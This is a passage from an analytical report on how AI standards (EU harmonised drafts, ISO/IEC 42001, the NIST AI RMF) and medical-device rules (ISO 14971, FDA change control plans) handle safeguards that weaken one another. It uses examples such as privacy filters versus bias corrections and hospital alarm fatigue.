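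The clause on overall residual risk looks more promising, because it concerns the system as a whole. According to VDE, the provider assesses this risk after putting all the safeguards in place, and may not sell the system if the risk is unacceptable. Serious interference between safeguards could therefore stop a sale. But the draft sets no acceptable risk levels and lets the provider choose its own criteria, so a system could meet lenient criteria even if one safeguard had badly weakened another.

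Bisconti and Galisai give a good reason for leaving the limits out. A standard for all kinds of AI can't set one acceptable error rate, because a rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the methods and sector standards add the limits. Interaction tests would suit this arrangement. In the earlier data leakage example, a general standard could require the provider to measure leakage with and without the bias correction and report the difference, and a hiring standard could set the largest acceptable difference.

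They also suggest that a standard might require providers to publish a statement of which functions their tests cover and "which interactions are not yet tested", with a schedule for testing more. They don't say whether they mean interactions between safeguards. Applying the idea to safeguards would take little effort, and customers and authorities would at least know which combinations nobody had tested.

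Another of their proposals could hide side effects if providers applied it too literally. They want records that trace each hazard to the safeguards against it, and each safeguard to the tests that check it. Such records would show that a privacy filter had passed a privacy test, but not that a bias correction had raised the privacy risk, unless somebody also linked that correction to privacy.

### Who is responsible for the joint effect?

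Different working groups of JTC 21 write the standards for different safeguards.

| Document | Subject | Working group |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Operational aspects |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Operational aspects |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Engineering aspects |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data | Engineering aspects |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, originally with transparency and human oversight | Foundational and societal aspects |
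| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Foundational and societal aspects |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity aspects |

This division puts the two sides of some known clashes under different standards. Adversarial training, for example, improves robustness, which one standard covers, but weakens privacy, which falls mostly under the cybersecurity standard. The Commission anticipated this problem and asked the standards bodies to keep their work on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity coherent. It did not request a separate privacy standard, so there may be no companion document that calls for providers to check whether a new safeguard makes a model leak more personal data. The only remaining place for such a check is the risk management standard, which treats privacy as one of the fundamental rights it protects.

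The risk management draft makes only one other standard part of its requirements, prEN 18229-1, and cites it under a title that includes logging, transparency and human oversight. Three weeks after the risk management draft went out for comment, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) went out with a title that mentions only logging. The mismatch is easy to correct, but it suggests that the groups have had trouble keeping even two closely related drafts consistent.

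Two documents explain how the standards fit together, but neither creates a duty. One is an information-only annex to the quality management standard. The other is a technical report on the architecture of the whole set. BSI, the British standards body, says the report contains no requirements or guidance and gives no presumption of compliance.

The provider is legally responsible for the finished system, however many standards it uses. The October 2025 draft of the quality management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), went further and required the provider to make a "specific role" responsible for approving risk control measures. One person or office would therefore see every safeguard, but could still approve them one at a time.

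Of all these documents, the same draft came closest to banning interference between safeguards. It required a provider to write down the requirements for its AI system, including those for safeguards, and stated that they must be "not in conflict with each other". This rule would catch the clash on Claude Fable 5, because "delete every prompt at once" and "search the last 30 days of prompts" contradict each other as written. It might miss the clash between a watermark and private training, since a provider can require both without contradicting itself and discover the problem only when it trains the model.

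The draft also required the provider to review the requirements before a system goes on sale and make sure that they "can be met", which might help in such cases. For the watermark and private training, the obvious way to find out would be to test both together. But the draft didn't specify a test, and JTC 21 revised the text before publication, so these rules may have changed. The draft allowed a provider to use prEN 18228, the risk management standard, "in whole or in part", so a good clause on interactions in that standard would not bind every company that follows the quality management standard.

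### What the ISO standards for AI cover

Many companies already use the international standards ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894. Both mainly concern how an organisation manages AI, whereas Article 9 concerns whether a particular system is safe enough to sell.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, as the first international standard for AI management systems. The standard covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures, and lists 38 controls under nine objectives. It requires the organisation to assess its AI risks and the effects of systems that could seriously affect people or society. An accredited body can certify that the organisation meets the standard. A certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year.

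ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to check that its risk treatments work, and to treat any new risks it finds in its assessments. These would include risks created by a safeguard, but only once someone had found them. Dhiman's account mentions no requirement to test a product's safeguards together.

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, to AI. ISO 31000 warns that treating one risk can introduce new ones, which the organisation then has to manage. This states the problem more clearly than anything in the public parts of prEN 18228. But both ISO documents offer guidance rather than requirements, and ISO 31000 defines risk management as a way of directing an organisation, as Schuett points out in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*. prEN 18228 expressly excludes risks faced by organisations. It covers the risk that somebody might misuse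 the conversations stored under Anthropic's 30-day rule, because that is a risk to the people who wrote them, but not the loss of business that Anthropic expected from the rule.

A certificate for good management therefore doesn't show that a product's safeguards work together. The company in the data leakage example could have an excellent procedure for reviewing risks, and an auditor could confirm that the right people met, considered the bias correction and signed the form. The certificate would be accurate, but the hiring tool would still leak personal data in 12% of attempts, which someone could discover only by testing the tool.

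ISO/IEC 42001 also has no special status under the AI Act. European standards bodies have been considering whether to adopt it as a European standard, but ETUC reports that they don't intend it to become a harmonised one. A company can use the standard to organise its work, and a well-run company is more likely to notice that two of its teams have built safeguards that clash. But the company will still need other evidence that its system complies with Article 9.

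## What does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework ask for?

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, warns that the qualities of a trustworthy AI system affect one another. But none of its 72 recommended outcomes explicitly asks organisations to test whether one safeguard weakens another or creates a new risk. A few come close, and an organisation that followed them carefully would find some of these problems.

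NIST is a US government agency, and Congress told it to write the framework in a 2020 law. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the result as a voluntary resource for organisations of all sizes and in all sectors. According to the framework, a trustworthy AI system has seven characteristics. It does its job reliably, avoids endangering people, withstands attacks and faults, is open about how it works and who answers for it, produces results that people can understand, protects privacy, and keeps harmful bias under control. The work of achieving this falls under four functions:

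- Govern: set policies and decide who is responsible for what.
- Map: work out how people will use the system and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test the system and track its risks.
- Manage: decide which risks to treat first, treat them, and keep watching.

Each function has numbered subcategories, such as MEASURE 2.10 on privacy risk. A subcategory states an outcome but doesn't set a method or a pass mark. Organisations may work towards all of the subcategories or only some.

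### Trade-offs between goals

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter on the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, warns that addressing them individually "will not ensure AI system trustworthiness", because trade-offs are usually involved. It adds that a system is only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristics, so a very secure system is still a bad one if it treats people unfairly.

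The chapter gives several examples. Making a model easier to interpret may make it harder to protect privacy. An organisation may have to choose between a more accurate model and one whose decisions people can understand. Accuracy can also conflict with robustness. When data are scarce, privacy techniques can make a system less accurate, which affects decisions about fairness.

Suppose a privacy method randomly shifts every count in a dataset by about 5. That is an error of 0.1% for a group of 5,000 people but 10% for a group of 50, so decisions about the smaller group become much less reliable. This loss of reliability is a side effect of a safeguard, like those that Meng and colleagues measured in language models.

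The other examples are mostly about goals. A bank that picks a simple scoring formula over a more accurate neural network has made a trade-off, but it may not have installed any safeguards. NIST notes that analysis can measure a trade-off but can't determine how to resolve it, because that depends on people's values.

Knowing which goals are in tension doesn't show which safeguards will interfere with each other. In Szyller and Asokan's experiments, private training ruined the watermark but not the radioactive data, although both are used to prove ownership. A company that had only discussed how to balance privacy against ownership could not have known this.

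Safeguards can also interfere with each other without anyone having to give up a goal. Anthropic at first gave up some privacy to monitor misuse, but a later redesign reduced the conflict, so at least part of it came from how the company had built the two safeguards. A manager who treated the conflict as a trade-off might have kept the first solution.

### What the subcategories cover

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has a copy of the *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) that includes every subcategory. The subcategories below are the most relevant to interactions between safeguards.

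| Subcategory | What the organisation does | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 4.2 | Lists the internal risk controls for the system's components | Whether the controls affect one another |
| MEASURE 1.2 | Regularly assesses how well existing controls work | Why a control has become less effective |
| MEASURE 2.3 | Measures performance in conditions similar to real use | How the system would perform with other sets of safeguards |
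| MEASURE 2.5 to 2.11 | Evaluates validity, safety, security, transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness | Any connection between the results |
| MEASURE 3.1 | Tracks existing, unanticipated and emergent risks | Harm that nobody notices in use |
| MANAGE 1.4 | Documents the risks left for customers and users | Risks it believes it has already dealt with |

Together, these provisions could do much to reveal interference between safeguards. In the earlier data leakage example, a company would list the privacy filter and the bias correction under MAP 4.2. It would then measure leakage in realistic conditions under MEASURE 2.3 and 2.10, with both safeguards on, and get 12%. If it had also assessed the filter under MEASURE 1.2 before adding the bias correction, it would have recorded 5%, and anyone comparing the two figures would see that something had gone wrong.

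But this depends on luck. MEASURE 1.2 calls for regular assessments, which could be yearly. If the company had also updated the model and changed its test during the year, nobody could tell how much of the rise from 5% to 12% came from the bias correction. The framework doesn't call for an assessment whenever a safeguard is added, which is when a before-and-after comparison would be most informative.

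MEASURE 1.1 advises organisations to start with the most significant risks and to document the ones they will not or cannot measure. Starting there makes sense when money is short, but side effects often appear in risks that looked minor. A developer who judged the Mistral model described earlier by its refusals alone might have ranked privacy near the bottom and missed the extra leakage that Safe Unlearning caused. MEASURE 2.13 might help, because it calls for organisations to evaluate whether their metrics and testing processes are effective. A developer who followed it carefully would check whether counting refusals is a good test of privacy.

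Another problem is that MANAGE 1.4 defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Read literally, this leaves out any risk that has a safeguard against it, even if another safeguard has made the first much weaker. The company in the example has a privacy filter, so it could record leakage as mitigated and not tell its customers about the 12%. I doubt NIST intended this, but a form built on the definition could easily lead to it.

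Two other passages come close to requiring a review of the risks that safeguards create. The heading of MAP 4 calls for organisations to map the risks and benefits of "all components of the AI system". A filter or a monitoring tool is a component, so its risks should count, including the privacy risk from the conversations it stores. Adversarial training fits less well, because it changes the model itself and leaves no separate component to map. The subcategories are narrower than the heading. MAP 4.1 covers approaches to mapping technology and legal risks, especially those from other companies' data and software, and MAP 4.2 covers only the list of controls.

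GOVERN 1.7 more explicitly calls for organisations to retire AI systems in a way that "does not increase risks". This is close to a rule against side effects, but it applies when a system leaves service. Oddly, the framework has no matching outcome for putting a safeguard into service.

The introduction to the Map function says that the people in charge of one stage of an AI system's life often can't see or control the others, so good intentions at one stage can be "undermined via interactions with decisions and conditions in other, later activities". This describes the problem of the data supplier whose mark stops working once a customer uses adversarial training. But the passage only explains why mapping is useful, and no subcategory includes a corresponding check on safeguards.

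### The Playbook and the Generative AI Profile

The Playbook, a companion to the framework, suggests actions for each subcategory. NIST says it is "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety", and organisations can use as many or as few suggestions as they like.

Its chapter on the Manage function, NIST's *Manage*, mentions trade-offs several times. As in the framework itself, these are trade-offs between trustworthiness characteristics. Under MANAGE 1.1, organisations should regularly assess and document how the system performs on these characteristics. Under MANAGE 2.1, they should consult outside experts and communities about how to balance the characteristics.

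The suggestions for MANAGE 2.2 include a long list of possible controls. One item lists "robust models" and "differential privacy" together as security measures, with no warning that they may conflict. Song and colleagues found that adversarial training, a common way to make a model robust, can expose the records that differential privacy is meant to protect. Another item is deleting personal data on request. A reader could adopt the whole list and have no reason to check whether its items work together.

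MANAGE 2.2 also suggests collecting feedback from users and affected groups on how changes to a deployed system may cause harm that its developers can't see. This feedback could reveal a side effect, but only after it had affected someone who noticed and complained. People usually won't know if a model has leaked their email address to a stranger.

The suggestion closest to a leave-one-out test comes under MANAGE 2.4, which is about switching off systems that misbehave. Organisations should use change management "to understand the upstream and downstream consequences" of bypassing or deactivating a system or its components. If a content filter is one of them, this means finding out what else would change without it. But the suggestion is for emergencies and retirements, and an organisation can follow it by analysing the consequences without running a test. Engineers would learn more by switching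 off each safeguard in a test environment before launch.

For MANAGE 4.1, the Playbook suggests testing a system after deployment for validity, bias, privacy and security, along with regular red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses. This is joint measurement in that it covers several risks on a complete system. It would detect plainly excessive leakage but would not show which safeguard had caused it.

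NIST added the Generative AI Profile in July 2024. A profile adapts the framework to a particular sector or technology, and Dhiman counts twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions in this one. One action, under MEASURE 2.7, is to verify that fine-tuning does not compromise safety and security controls. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. Developers use it to add many safeguards, so the action covers cases such as anti-bias training that makes a model refuse fewer dangerous requests. This is closer to an interference test than any of the framework's own subcategories. However, it doesn't cover conflicts outside the model, such as a zero-retention policy that leaves no stored traffic to search, and the developer still chooses how to verify the result.

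A user of the framework could also find a better rule elsewhere. In its passage on safety, NIST advises organisations to take cues from fields such as transport and healthcare and to align with existing standards for their sector. A company that did so might find the clause on risks from control measures in ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, but it would have to look for the clause itself.

### The missing guidance on trade-offs

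NIST knew in 2023 that its advice on trade-offs was incomplete. The Roadmap it published with the framework lists ten priorities for further work, and the fourth is guidance on "tradeoffs and relationships" among the characteristics. NIST said it planned to study the key concepts and develop guidance with the wider community, but its involvement in the Roadmap's work would depend partly on resources.

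NIST does not seem to have published that guidance. The framework's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists the Playbook, the Roadmap, a crosswalk to other standards, a set of outside perspectives, the Generative AI Profile and a newer concept note, but nothing on trade-offs. Other NIST publications may cover parts of the subject. Still, companies have little more official guidance on conflicts between privacy and fairness than they had in early 2023.

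The guidance might not have solved the problem of interference anyway, since the Roadmap describes it as a way to balance characteristics according to the values at stake. But the word "relationships" could cover more than balancing. Anyone who studied how privacy and security affect each other in real systems would soon find safeguards that disable one another.

### The revision and the newer drafts

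NIST is revising the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these instructions concerns interactions between safeguards, but they could affect testing indirectly. If NIST reads the instruction on diversity broadly and cuts back MEASURE 2.11, which covers fairness and bias, organisations would have less reason to check whether a privacy safeguard had made a system less fair.

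NIST does not seem to have released a revised version yet. Its main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), which it renamed and last changed on 30 September 2026, still links to the existing framework. NIST has said it will update the Playbook only after the framework.

In the meantime, NIST has been working on several related documents:

| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Cybersecurity and AI |
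| Control overlays for AI systems | In development | Security controls for AI |
| Profile for critical infrastructure | Concept note, April 2026 | AI in essential services |
| Guidance on public AI documentation | First draft, July 2026 | What developers publish about their systems |
| TEVV-Athlon | Public draft, August 2026 | How to design an AI evaluation |

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), applies NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing the parts of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and stopping attacks that use AI. Comments closed in January 2026, and National Law Review reports that an initial public draft is to follow. The control overlays will adapt NIST's existing catalogue of security and privacy controls to AI systems. Both projects will probably lead organisations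 to install more security measures. This is good for security, but each added measure could also affect privacy, fairness or existing measures, and a security team may not be the one that tests for those effects.

The planned profile for critical infrastructure may be a better place for interaction testing than the main framework, which has to suit every organisation. NIST says the profile will point operators towards specific practices. Operators of power stations and water systems also have long experience with safety equipment that must not fail together.

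TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the TEVV-Athlon as a four-stage method that helps organisations build evaluations around their own objectives instead of relying on one standard test. An organisation could make finding out how its safeguards interact one of those objectives, but presumably won't if it has never thought about it. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

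The documentation guidance could matter more than it first seems. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST plans to submit a final draft of it to a standards organisation. If the finished template had a line for the combinations of safeguards that a developer had tested, customers could at least see when a developer listed none.

### How a voluntary framework gains legal force

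NIST can't fine anyone for ignoring the framework, but a customer can write it into a contract, and a supplier that then ignores it is in breach. Dhiman reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the framework as an expected baseline. Courts and regulators may also use a voluntary document to judge whether a company was careful enough. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says the Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs.

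A contract that cites the framework can only require what the framework contains. Suppose a hospital requires its supplier to "follow the NIST AI RMF". The supplier can argue that it has done so by applying only some of the subcategories, because the framework lets organisations choose among them. If the hospital names MEASURE 2.10, it will get a documented examination of privacy risk, but no limit on that risk and no comparison of the system with and without its bias correction. To get that interaction test, the hospital would have to write it into the contract.

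Colorado went further and put the framework into a statute. Its 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, was aimed at discrimination by AI systems in important decisions such as hiring and lending. The act gave companies an affirmative defence, which protects a defendant even if the accusation is true. To use it, a company had to have discovered and corrected the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise to be following the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework.

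This gave companies some reason to look for side effects. If a new privacy safeguard made a lender's system discriminate, the lender could use the defence if it had found and fixed the problem itself, but not if it had never checked. But the incentive covered only discrimination. A bias correction that leaked applicants' data would not have violated the act, so the act gave companies no reason to test for the leak.

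Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026, so companies can no longer rely on the original defence. The federal government had already rescinded, in January 2025, the 2023 executive order that promoted the framework. These changes affected the framework's legal weight but not its text.

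## How do medical-device rules treat risks created by safeguards?

ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, requires a manufacturer to check whether its safeguards create new risks or change existing ones, and to record what it finds. The manufacturer can run a test or rely on other evidence.

The current edition, ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The standard doesn't set acceptable levels of risk, so each manufacturer writes its own criteria.

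### Alarm fatigue

Hospital monitors are a well-documented example of safeguards that interfere with each other. An intensive care monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and oxygen, and sounds an alarm when any of them looks wrong. Each alarm protects against a particular danger, but nurses who hear alarms all day, most of them false, start to ignore them or switch them off. Researchers call this alarm fatigue. As a result, adding one alarm makes the others less effective.

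For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Many were silent messages, but nurses still heard an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signaled serious heart-rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. Brushing one's teeth could trigger a false alarm. Many correct alarms also needed no response. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

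Drew and colleagues also describe a patient's death at a US hospital that made the news in 2010. The monitor had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Some of the audible alarms in San Francisco came from the hospital's own settings. The manufacturer had set the monitor to show a silent message for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. The hospital changed this to a beep, and patients who were always in atrial fibrillation then set off a great many alarms. Drew and colleagues recommended an alarm only when the irregular rhythm starts or stops.

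### One alarm, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer wants its monitor to beep whenever it detects atrial fibrillation. The steps below follow *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022), but the figures are invented.

The manufacturer first estimates the risk without the new alarm, for example by multiplying the chance of a hazardous situation by the chance that it causes harm. If atrial fibrillation goes unnoticed in 100 of every 10,000 patients, and 2% of those 100 have a stroke, the risk is 2 strokes per 10,000 patients. The manufacturer's criteria allow at most 1 case per 10,000 patients for any harm as serious as a stroke or death, so the manufacturer needs a safeguard. It then works through clauses 7 and 8 of the standard and keeps the results in a risk management file.

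| Clause | What the file records |
|---|---|
| 7.1 Choose a safeguard | A safer basic design would be the first choice, but no monitor design can prevent atrial fibrillation. The second choice is a protective measure, such as an alarm. The third is a warning or instructions for users. The manufacturer chooses an alarm. |
| 7.2 Implement and verify it | Software tests confirm that the monitor beeps when it should. In a simulated ward, the alarm cuts unnoticed cases from 100 to 20 per 10,000 patients. |
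| 7.3 Evaluate the residual risk | 2% of 20 is 0.4 strokes per 10,000, which is under the limit. |
| 7.4 Weigh benefits against risk | Not needed, because the residual risk is acceptable. |
| 7.5 Check for risks from the safeguard | Nurses miss more alarms for a low heart rate. Deaths rise from 0.5 to 2 per 10,000, which is over the limit, so the alarm needs a redesign. |
| 7.6 Check for completeness | The manufacturer has dealt with every hazardous situation it identified, including missed alarms. |
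| 8 Evaluate the overall residual risk | A team of clinicians and engineers weighs all the remaining risks together against the benefits of the monitor. |

The figures for clause 7.5 come from a second trial in the simulated ward. In this example, 50 of every 10,000 patients develop a dangerously low heart rate, and half of those whose alarm goes unanswered die. Nurses miss 2% of these alarms without the new beep and 8% with it, so deaths per 10,000 patients rise from 0.5 (50 × 0.02 × 0.5) to 2 (50 × 0.08 × 0.5).

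The manufacturer then tries the design that Drew and colleagues recommended and goes through the steps again.

| Design | Strokes per 10,000 patients | Deaths per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm for atrial fibrillation | 2 | 0.5 |
| Beeps throughout | 0.4 | 2 |
| Beeps at the start and end only | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Only the third design meets the limit for both harms. The second design would have passed under clauses 7.1 to 7.4, which cover only the risk that the alarm is meant to reduce.

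Evaluating overall residual risk can find problems that checking one safeguard at a time would miss. Van Vroonhoven gives two examples: several small risks may add up to a large one, and a single safeguard that controls two independent risks may be unacceptable. On the monitor, both alarms might depend on one loudspeaker, so a broken loudspeaker would silence them both. Functional-safety standards treat such shared failures in much more detail.

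The manufacturer must also tell users about any significant residual risks. Once the monitor is on sale, the manufacturer has to actively collect information instead of waiting for complaints. If it learns that hospitals are turning silent messages into beeps, it should check whether the estimates in the file still hold.

### What clause 7.5 requires

Under clause 7.5, the manufacturer must review whether its safeguards introduce new hazards or change any risk it has already estimated. It must evaluate any new or increased risk and, where necessary, control it like any other. It must record the results of the review in the file.

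A manufacturer doesn't have to run an experiment, because ISO's definition of objective evidence includes observations, measurements, tests and other sources. The manufacturer in the example could have cited Drew and colleagues instead of running its second trial. Their study would have given it good reason to avoid constant beeping, but it still wouldn't have known whether nurses would miss 3% or 8% of the other alarms, and its decision depended on that difference.

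A careless manufacturer could write "no effect expected" and move on, much as an AI provider could under Article 9(4) of the AI Act. But clause 7.5 is more specific than that article's "due consideration", because it names the two things to look for and requires the manufacturer to act on any unacceptable increase in risk. The file must also link each hazard to its safeguards and residual risk, so an auditor can see where an entry is missing.

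Van Vroonhoven discourages manufacturers from estimating the theoretical risk of a device without a safeguard that is always part of its design. This makes sense for a cover over a high-voltage part, since nobody would sell the device without one, but it could make interference harder to find. Suppose the beep for atrial fibrillation had been part of the monitor from the start. The manufacturer would find 2 deaths per 10,000 and know that the risk was too high, but not that the beep caused three-quarters of the deaths. A leave-one-out test would show this by comparing the risk with and without the beep.

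### How regulators enforce it

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to manage risk. ISO 14971 is voluntary, but its European version is a harmonised standard under that regulation. For most devices above the lowest risk class, a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a national authority) must also approve the manufacturer's quality system. It must examine technical files too, though sometimes only a sample of them. It audits the manufacturer at least once a year and visits unannounced at least once every five years. By contrast, most providers of the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act will assess themselves.

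Manufacturers can also decide against a safeguard, such as an alarm, that would do more harm than good. According to BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, further controls may be unnecessary if a risk is already as low as possible, particularly where another control could worsen the balance of benefit and risk.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before sale and inspects manufacturers. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that the agency must refuse premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices, if the manufacturer's methods or facilities violate FDA's quality rules. For devices on the lighter 510(k) route, FDA can refuse clearance on this ground only if the violation is likely to pose a serious risk to health. Since February 2026, the quality rules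 have incorporated ISO 13485, a standard for manufacturers' quality systems. It requires manufacturers to document how they manage risk and refers them to ISO 14971 for further information, but does not require them to follow it.

No one seems to have published figures on how well manufacturers carry out the clause 7.5 review, and their risk files are mostly confidential. The history of alarm fatigue suggests that the review has not been enough. The 2007 edition of the standard already required it, but Drew and colleagues recorded their alarms in 2013. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* summarises a national survey from 2005 and 2006 in which 78% of more than 1,300 hospital staff said that nuisance alarms led clinicians to disable alarms inappropriately. The number of deaths is uncertain. *Nurse Competence on Physiologic Monitors Use* cites an FDA report of 566 alarm-related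 deaths, while *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate* cites 98 incidents between 2009 and 2012, 80 of them fatal. These counts cover all problems with alarms, so they don't show how many people died because of alarm fatigue.

Manufacturers are only partly to blame for the excess alarms, which Drew and colleagues attribute to a mixture of hospitals' alarm settings, patients' conditions and weak algorithms. Better software could have prevented some false alarms by using all seven available heart signals. But clause 7.5 applies to one manufacturer's device at a time, and a nurse may hear alarms from a monitor, a ventilator and several pumps made by different companies. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, responded by requiring hospitals, from 2014, to identify their most important alarms and, from 2016, to set policies for alarm safety and train their staff.

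### Applying the standard to machine learning

For three years, the main guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning was AAMI TIR34971, which the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a US body, developed with BSI. In June, ISO (2026) published its own guidance, ISO/TS 24971-2, which explains, clause by clause, what ISO 14971 means for devices that learn from data, but adds no requirements.

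The final draft, which ISO (2026) put to a vote from February to May, has no separate heading for risks that arise from safeguards. It may cover them under "Residual risk evaluation and subsequent steps", but that section shares a single page with the guidance on overall residual risk, which leaves little room for detail. Manufacturers still have the duty in clause 7.5 but seem to get little help with it.

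The draft does mention two possible side effects of AI safeguards. It recommends that the risk management team include people who understand how transparency and explanations affect clinicians' use of a device, including whether they could bias how clinicians interpret its output. An explanation meant to help a doctor catch the model's mistakes might instead make a wrong answer more convincing. A note to the definition of transparency also warns that disclosing the wrong details can violate security or privacy requirements.

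NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a testing and certification organisation, praises the published version's table of hazards and possible controls but finds that the guidance rarely explains how to measure the risks it names. A manufacturer would have to find its own method and sample size to test whether retraining a model to reduce bias had made it less accurate for other patients.

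ISO excludes devices that use large language models or other generative AI. NSF considers this boundary unclear, because such models also fit the document's definition of machine learning. Some devices use a language model only to choose from a fixed list of answers, and their manufacturers will have to decide for themselves whether the guidance applies. NSF adds that the guidance works best for models with a limited range of outputs and a clear right answer, which describes most machine-learning devices now on sale but not general-purpose chatbots.

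### Planned changes to AI devices

FDA's guidance on changes to AI devices comes closer to recommending an interaction test than either ISO document. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before it makes a significant change. However, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device and, if FDA authorises the plan, make the listed changes without applying again.

The plan describes the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected impact. In the impact assessment, FDA recommends that the manufacturer:

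1. compare the device with each change made separately to the device with no changes;
2. discuss the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias;
3. explain how its tests will keep the device safe and effective;
4. discuss how making one change affects another;
5. describe the cumulative impact of all the changes.

Suppose a manufacturer plans two changes to an AI monitor. One retrains the model to produce fewer false alarms, and the other adjusts it for patients with pacemakers. If the manufacturer measures missed emergencies with neither change, with each change alone, and with both, it can calculate the interaction contrast from those four figures. FDA also recommends checking features that a change isn't meant to affect but might. Such a check could reveal that the retrained model misses more cases of a dangerously low heart rate.

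The guidance is a limited model for interaction testing. It only calls for the manufacturer to "discuss" how one change affects another, although FDA separately recommends testing the whole device after each change and, where applicable, after all of them. A plan covers future changes, so it need not compare the safeguards already in the device. The guidance is also non-binding, but once FDA has authorised a plan, departing from it would generally make the device illegal to sell, and the agency can seek a seizure or an injunction. A manufacturer that includes an interaction test in its plan therefore has a strong legal reason to carry it out.

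FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025. The agency's priorities for the year ending September 2027 include final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life and draft guidance on generative AI, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August, which drew more than 500 comments whose advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

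According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), FDA's framework classifies devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. Interference between safeguards mostly affects how often wrong outputs get through, so this classification would not account for it. FDA would have to address interference through the evidence it expects for each class.

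### What carries over to other AI systems

The procedure in clause 7.5 would work for almost any AI system. A company that adds a bias correction can check whether it creates new risks or changes known ones, deal with any new or increased risks, and record the results. The lesson from alarm fatigue also applies wherever AI safeguards depend on human reviewers. If a company adds a second filter that sends doubtful cases to the same reviewers, they may examine the first filter's cases less carefully, which a test of the software alone would not detect.

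Other parts of the medical approach are harder to apply to AI. A device has an intended use, which includes a medical purpose, a group of patients and a setting, so the manufacturer of the monitor can list most of the hazardous situations and check each safeguard against them. Claude Fable 5's uses are not limited in this way. Its developer can check a new safeguard against known risks, such as cyberattacks and leaked personal data, but its list of risks will never be close to complete.

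The definition of harm is also too narrow for many AI systems. ISO counts data as property, so a leak or loss of data can qualify as harm, and its machine-learning guidance discusses bias at length. But a hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnicity may not injure anyone or damage any property. A company that applied the definition strictly could therefore overlook that a privacy safeguard had made its hiring tool less fair. The same gap matters if the Commission considers exempting medical devices from Article 9(4). The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, so the exemption would be easier to justify for risks to health than for discrimination.

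Physical harms are also easier to compare. A clinical team can weigh strokes per 10,000 patients against deaths per 10,000, even though the two are not equally bad. It is harder to decide whether a fall of three percentage points in biased answers is worth a rise of two points in leaked email addresses. A company could avoid the comparison by setting a separate limit for each risk, as the monitor's manufacturer did.

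Finally, the medical-device rules work best when designs change slowly. A change control plan lets a manufacturer update a device often, but only in ways it described in advance. An AI company that discovers a new attack may want a new filter in place the next day, and it couldn't have described that filter beforehand. It would need a short set of interaction tests that it could run within hours, followed by a fuller review once the filter was in use.

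## How do functional-safety standards keep safeguards from defeating each other?

Functional-safety standards require engineers to look for single causes that could disable several safeguards at once, and to show that a fault in one part of a system won't spread to another. A related standard for machinery requires designers to check whether a protective measure creates a new hazard. These checks can still miss the harm done by a safeguard that works as designed, such as the cockpit door that kept the captain out on Germanwings flight 9525 in 2015.

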